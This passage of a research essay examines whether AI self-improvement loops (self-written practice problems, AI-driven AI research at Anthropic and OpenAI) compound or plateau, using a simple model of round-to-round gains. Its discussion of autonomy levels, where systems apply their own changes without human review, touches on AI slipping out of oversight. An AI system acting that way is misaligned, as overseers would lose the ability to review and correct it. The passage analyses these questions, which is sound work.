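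Suppose, as a simplified example, that one round contains 90% algebra and 10% geometry, and the next contains half of each. If the small model tracks only the topic, its average error rises from 0.47 to 1.74 bits, a gain of 1.27. If the mix instead goes from half and half to 90% algebra, the average error is 1 bit both times. The gain is zero even though the material has changed considerably, because the loss of variety exactly cancels the effect of the change. The measure tracks novelty, which is not necessarily worth learning, so a round of random nonsense would get a high score.

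In one 15-round run based on R-Zero, the gain fell to zero in round 3 and accuracy peaked in round 4. The table shows how the model's results then changed on 500 separate problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
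| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Wang and colleagues present this decline alongside the argument that closed loops can't create information, but this run marked answers against the true ones, so it wasn't closed. A shortage of outside information therefore can't fully explain the fall, and the loss of variety looks like a better explanation. Correct marks didn't prevent a decline in Lin's programming runs either.

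The measure seems useful for deciding when to stop. In all six training loops, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two rounds in a row below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% when training continued. This was within a percentage point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time.

Progress resumed when Wang and colleagues added questions from public mathematics collections. They discarded the solutions, so the model still had to work out the answers. Its average mathematics score rose from 53.6 to 55.7, which suggests that the model could still learn but the loop had run short of useful questions.

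### Which limit matters in which case

The best way to find out what stopped a loop from improving is to change one part and see whether progress resumes. The checker limited majority-vote training on DAPO, since training on true answers reached a higher level. Self-Questioning will probably reach the same limit if it runs long enough, because its solver also learns from its own most common answer.

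R-Zero also had a weak checker, but its supply of useful problems mattered at least as much, since R-Diverse used the same kind of vote with more varied questions and improved for longer. SGS also did worse when its generator was frozen or never saw the targets. It is unclear what limits the full version of SGS, partly because some of the unsolved theorems may be false.

**Too little variety in the solver's answers** limited the gains when SGS used a different training rule, CISPO, even though Lean still checked every proof accurately. Lin's programming runs may have failed for the same reason.

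**The starting model** limited Absolute Zero's gains when that model was Llama. The starting model also seems to have limited test-time practice in programming, which barely helped with problems that the model rarely solved. LADDER's remaining failures may have the same cause, but its practice problems never changed during training, and nobody has tested whether harder ones would have helped.

For addition, AlphaProof and SOAR, the experiments ended too soon to tell.

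## Whether gains on narrow tasks extend to open-ended growth

A loop that is about to level off and one that could continue for years may look alike after a few rounds. A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose the first round of training adds g points to a score, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If r is below 1, the total approaches g/(1 − r). For example, gains that start at 10, 5 and 2.5 points have r = 0.5, so their total approaches 20. If r is 1, every round adds g and the total has no limit. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. The table assumes a first gain of 10 points.

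| r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 61 | 573 | None |

The experiments with self-written problems show that g, the gain from the first round of practice, can be large. Open-ended growth depends on r, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, which takes many rounds to measure. If the first gain is 10 points, the totals after five rounds for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 are only 20 points apart, although the total for 0.9 will never exceed 100 points while the total for 1.1 grows without limit.

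The total can also grow without limit while the gains keep shrinking, if r rises towards 1. If the nth round adds 10/n points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, and the total eventually passes any number. But it takes 83 rounds to reach 50 points and more than 12,000 to reach 100, so in practice this growth would be hard to tell from a plateau.

### Gains from round to round

Most published results are far from the borderline for open-ended growth. R-Zero's four rounds changed the 4-billion-weight model's mathematics average by +5.5, +0.3, +0.7 and −2.6 points. R-Diverse did better, adding 6.4 points in its first round and 3.6 in total over the next four, if it started from the same score. A constant ratio r of about 0.36 between each round's gain and the previous one would give those totals, but it would also limit the total gain to about 10 points, which the run had already reached.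 When Wang and colleagues ran six loops for 15 rounds, all six eventually got worse, which no positive r can describe.

Addition is the exception. In the main run, the researchers lengthened the practice sums by one digit per round, so r was 1 by design. When they let the steps grow with the model's ability, progress sped up, and r, measured in digits, was above 1. But the same procedure works for sums of every length, which may not be true of harder integrals or theorems.

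### What a test score can hide

A score that can't exceed 100% must level off eventually, even if the model keeps improving. Suppose each round of training triples the odds of a right answer, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1. The score then rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96%. Gains of 25, 15 and 6 points look like an approaching plateau, although the odds still triple each round. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* notes that scores on difficult benchmarks often level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or unsolvable.

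A ceiling on scores doesn't explain R-Zero's results. Its average stalled at about 49%, where tripling the odds of a correct answer would have raised it to 74%. A ceiling also can't cause a score to fall.

A scale without a maximum avoids the ceiling, but r then depends on the unit. Anthropic reports that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, another Claude model managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, a third managed 12-hour tasks. In hours, the second year's gain was about seven times the first year's, so r is about 7. In doublings, the gain fell from 4.5 to 3, so r is about 0.7.

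METR, which measures these task lengths, is also running out of tasks long enough to test new models. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it could put the task length only at 16 hours or more. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

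### Gains beyond the training task

Even if a model stops improving on the task it practises, the practice could contribute to wider growth if the skills carry over to other tasks. Some skills do carry over. In Absolute Zero, practice on programs improved mathematics, and in R-Zero, practice on mathematics improved general reasoning. But these tests also had definite answers, and the models had seen a great deal of mathematics and reasoning in pretraining. The results therefore give little indication of whether practice on puzzles would help a model plan an experiment or judge an argument.

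In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) studied transfer in a loop without an exact checker. A generator altered problems from the 7,500 in MATH's training set and wrote an answer to each new one. The solver, Google's Gemma-2-9B, attempted each new problem 16 times. The researchers kept a problem if 10% to 90% of the attempts matched the generator's answer, then trained the solver on its own matching solutions. As in SOAR, a match doesn't prove that an answer is right.

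In the main experiments, the generator was a larger Gemma model with 27 billion weights. The solver had already trained on the original MATH problems and scored 38% on the MATH test. Training on the new problems raised its score to 47%. On the harder AIME contest, the share of problems it solved within 96 attempts rose from 20% to 25%. The improvement extended to harder problems, but only within contest mathematics.

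Variety in the practice problems mattered more for the AIME than for MATH. When Havrilla and colleagues chose problems to cover as many techniques as possible, the model solved 25% of AIME problems within 96 attempts, compared with 19% when the same number of problems were chosen at random. The advantage became clear only at 16 attempts or more, so the varied practice seems to have widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve.

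### Building on problems that may be wrong

Problems can keep getting harder only if the loop builds new ones from those it made earlier. Havrilla and colleagues tried this by returning the hardest solvable problems to the pool to be altered again. The version that also aimed for variety scored 44% on MATH, three percentage points below the version that always started from the original 7,500 problems.

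Errors seem to be part of the reason. The researchers compared the generator's answers with those of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found much less agreement on problems where the solver rarely matched the generator's answer. A problem can look hard because the generator's answer is wrong. If the loop then alters that problem, the new version is likely to be wrong too. The simpler version also produced more usable training examples, so errors may not account for the whole difference.

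Yet training on harder problems still helped. With about 33,000 examples, training on a set with an average solve rate of 20% gave a score more than 2.5 points higher than training on a set with an average of 80%. The solver could tolerate wrong answers in its practice material, but the loop did worse when it wrote new problems from that material. Without an exact checker, this is a serious obstacle to open-ended growth, as are the collapses that occur when a model marks its own work.

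### Do larger models gain more?

Ordinary growth in model size could sustain self-improvement if larger models gained much more from their own problems. Havrilla and colleagues tested this by having the same model write and solve the problems. After writing 300,000 problems, a model with 2 billion weights improved by 15% relative to its starting score, and one with 9 billion improved by 20%, from 38% to about 45.5%.

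Larger generators wrote better practice problems for the 9-billion-weight solver, but the extra benefit shrank as they grew. Problems from the 2-billion-weight generator raised the solver's score by about 5 points. Switching to the 9-billion-weight generator added another 2.5, and the 27-billion-weight one added 1.5 more. Increasing the number of problems also brought diminishing returns, and tripling it added about 1.5 points.

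Other experiments produced conflicting results on model size, with larger models gaining more in Absolute Zero but less in R-Zero. These models are all small by current standards, and their different starting scores make the comparisons difficult.

SPARQ's self-training experiment also lasted only one round, so it measured g for two models but not r. To measure r, the researchers would need to have the improved model write a second set of problems and compare the gain from that set with the gain from the first.

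### Improving the method as well as the model

A practice loop changes the model but leaves most of the training method as people designed it. R-Zero's third round used the same reward formula, filter and number of steps as its first. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey, describe one round of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾).

X is what changes in round k, such as the model's weights, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. In recursive self-improvement, the improver gets better too. Higher test scores don't show that it has, because a better solver may be no better at producing the next improvement. Liu and colleagues arrange the field into seven milestones. They put Absolute Zero and R-Zero at the second (training the model) and recursive self-improvement at the seventh.

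The improver matters because further gains usually get harder to find. Suppose the next gain of a given size takes b times as much work as the last, and the improver does a times as much useful work per round. Then the next round's gain is r = a/b times the last round's. If the required work doubles, r is 0.5 when the improver stays the same and 1.5 when it becomes three times as productive. SOAR and SGS train the generator, which improves one part of the improver, but people still design the rest.

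In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use an older distinction between weak and strong recursive self-improvement. The weak kind raises performance within a fixed method and brings diminishing returns, while the strong kind improves a system's ability to improve itself. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

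Zhang and colleagues also propose a reason, drawing on the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. They suggest that language models face a similar threshold, and that to cross it a model would have to obtain and modify an adequate description of its own workings. They judge that current models can do this only in part.

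This is still a hypothesis, since nobody knows how to measure a language model's complexity in the required sense. Building a better successor also probably doesn't require such complete self-knowledge. Human researchers have repeatedly built better models without fully understanding the models or their own brains. An AI agent in a laboratory can read and edit the code that will train its successor, even if it can't inspect its own reasoning.

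### AI systems that do AI research

At Anthropic, AI systems already do much of the research and engineering behind the next model, work that is very different from practising on self-written integrals. The company reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

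Some of the strongest results come from tasks with exact checks. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a fixed set of tests. As in LADDER, people supply the goal and the checker. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these gains don't translate into an equal speed-up of real training.

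Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research question, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

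Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had Claude models suggest a next step at each. A Claude judge that could see how each session had ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude was therefore useful for catching mistakes but hadn't matched the researchers' judgement overall. People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

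By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" meant it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

OpenAI published its own figures that month. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI had also reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could choose its own questions with less supervision.

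The 3.1 figure measures how much work the agents do, not how much they achieve. It would be just as high if the agents spent half their time on failed experiments. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. People at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide which systems to develop and release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

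*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes three degrees of autonomy in such loops. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal guides the changes and people audit the outcome. In the third, the system tests and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers fall into the second group, including most work on self-written problems. The accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI also describe people reviewing or auditing the work. Fully open-ended improvement, as the survey defines it, would also require the system to change the standards by which it judges success.

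### The recent fall in pretraining loss

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, the effect should eventually appear in new models. It could appear in their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published this loss for the company's models, measured on OpenAI's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

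In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After February 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

This could be a sign of compounding gains, but there are more ordinary explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it gained all at once from two years of human research and a large amount of unused computing power. The first model to benefit appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. If gw is right, the fast rate partly reflects catching up and may not last.

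The measurement may also be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little test text. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that broader indices of ability don't show the same break in trend, and that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs.

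Those indices show earlier accelerations. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts, argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could be the cause of both, because coding agents, which many people credit for Anthropic's acceleration, were too weak to explain OpenAI's.

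In the growth model, a one-time increase to a new steady rate corresponds to a larger g, with r still equal to 1. If AI research were compounding, the rate should rise again with each generation of models. The data so far are too few, and have too many possible explanations, to show whether this is happening.

### Proofs of open problems

The mathematical results of 2026 show how much AI systems have improved where a program can check the answers. They proved a series of open problems that year, including ten OpenAI results in August that came with Lean certificates. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for the first model to produce such results. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the next piece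 of text rose from about 40% to 47%.

How much self-written problems contributed to these results isn't publicly known. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many of its models' training problems the models wrote themselves. In the cases with fuller accounts, other methods mattered more. AlphaProof Nexus and *Eureka*, for example, relied on general models with feedback from Lean, not on training on variants. AlphaProof's 2024 Olympiad result is still the best-documented case in which training on variants helped solve very hard problems, and another model wrote those variants.

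The general models' earlier training may have included self-written problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cautions that outsiders can see the leading companies' methods only through what those companies publish. So although the proofs are strong evidence against a low ceiling on ability in checkable fields, they are weak evidence about which kind of training raised that ability.

Mathematics also has an endless supply of problems, so it is a natural place to look for open-ended growth. But Lean can't be used to distinguish important theorems from pointless ones, as the long "or" statements in SGS showed. Generations of mathematicians had already decided that the famous open problems were worth solving.

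### The case for compounding gains

Anthropic makes a strong case that gains will compound. It argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is already good at this work. Models may also learn to judge what to try next, as they have learned other skills they once lacked.

This argument requires only a program that can measure whether a change to training lowers the loss or saves computing time, not a checker for every subject, because a better training method can improve the model at many tasks at once. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told ABC News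 that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He considers the prospect extremely dangerous.

Anthropic argues that gains would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. That would require each new model to speed up the work again, because a single speed-up doesn't compound. A laboratory that works four times as fast only reaches the same results in a quarter of the time.

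The tasks that people keep also limit how far this can go. If people keep a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic discusses, limits how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of the work. If people keep 10% of the work and AI does the rest 10 times as fast, research as a whole speeds up 5.3 times. If AI does its part 100 times as fast, the overall speedup is 9.2 times, and it can't exceed 10 times however fast AI becomes. Going beyond that limit requires the human share to shrink as well.

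### Checking, experiments and computing power

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes checking as the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement. Across the papers it covers, the strongest gains come with formal verifiers and the weakest with a model's assessment of itself. Anthropic has already run into this bottleneck, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A better verifier doesn't solve the further problem of choosing what is worth checking.

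Even a perfect measure may be slow. LADDER's program could check an integral almost instantly, but fully testing a new pretraining method requires a full training run. The largest runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, so only three or four can be done in succession each year. Researchers test most ideas on small models first, but the results may not hold at full size, as with the Claude agents' work on supervision.

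Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow progress, however capable the AI researchers become. Anthropic lists this as one reason the trend might stall, but considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has levelled off yet. That is some evidence for continued growth, but it doesn't rule out a limit, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it slows.

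### Does practice only bring out what pretraining supplied?

Pachocki describes the many other methods used in AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, pretraining limits how much a model can gain from practising on problems it writes itself. The evidence on sharpening supports this, as does the finding that Qwen and Llama gained very different amounts from the same loop. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that researchers' attempts over the years to use models to improve other models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

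Even if later training only draws out abilities acquired in pretraining, the gains can be very large. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

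Models with downloadable weights show a similar pattern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that reasoning models with the same pretraining loss improved about 52% as fast as the best models of this kind overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). These comparisons cover everything that happens after pretraining, including practice on human-written problems and longer reasoning, so they don't show how much self-written problems contributed.

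In experiments with small models, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that changes in data between 2019 and 2025 made pretraining 12 times as efficient, while changes in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for large models, AI researchers might achieve more by finding or writing better training text than by redesigning the models.

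Growth could therefore be open-ended even if the gains from practice are bounded. Practice may add a limited amount to each pretrained model, with r well below 1, while research keeps producing better starting models. Total growth would then depend on how quickly those models arrive and whether each one speeds up work on the next. Pachocki combines both ideas. He attributes most of a model's intelligence to pretraining and expects AI to help improve pretraining.

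To estimate r for this larger loop, a company would have to measure how much each generation of models sped up the development of the next, separately from the effects of more computing power and staff. Anthropic's figures for code and OpenAI's figures for agents' workdays don't isolate that speedup.
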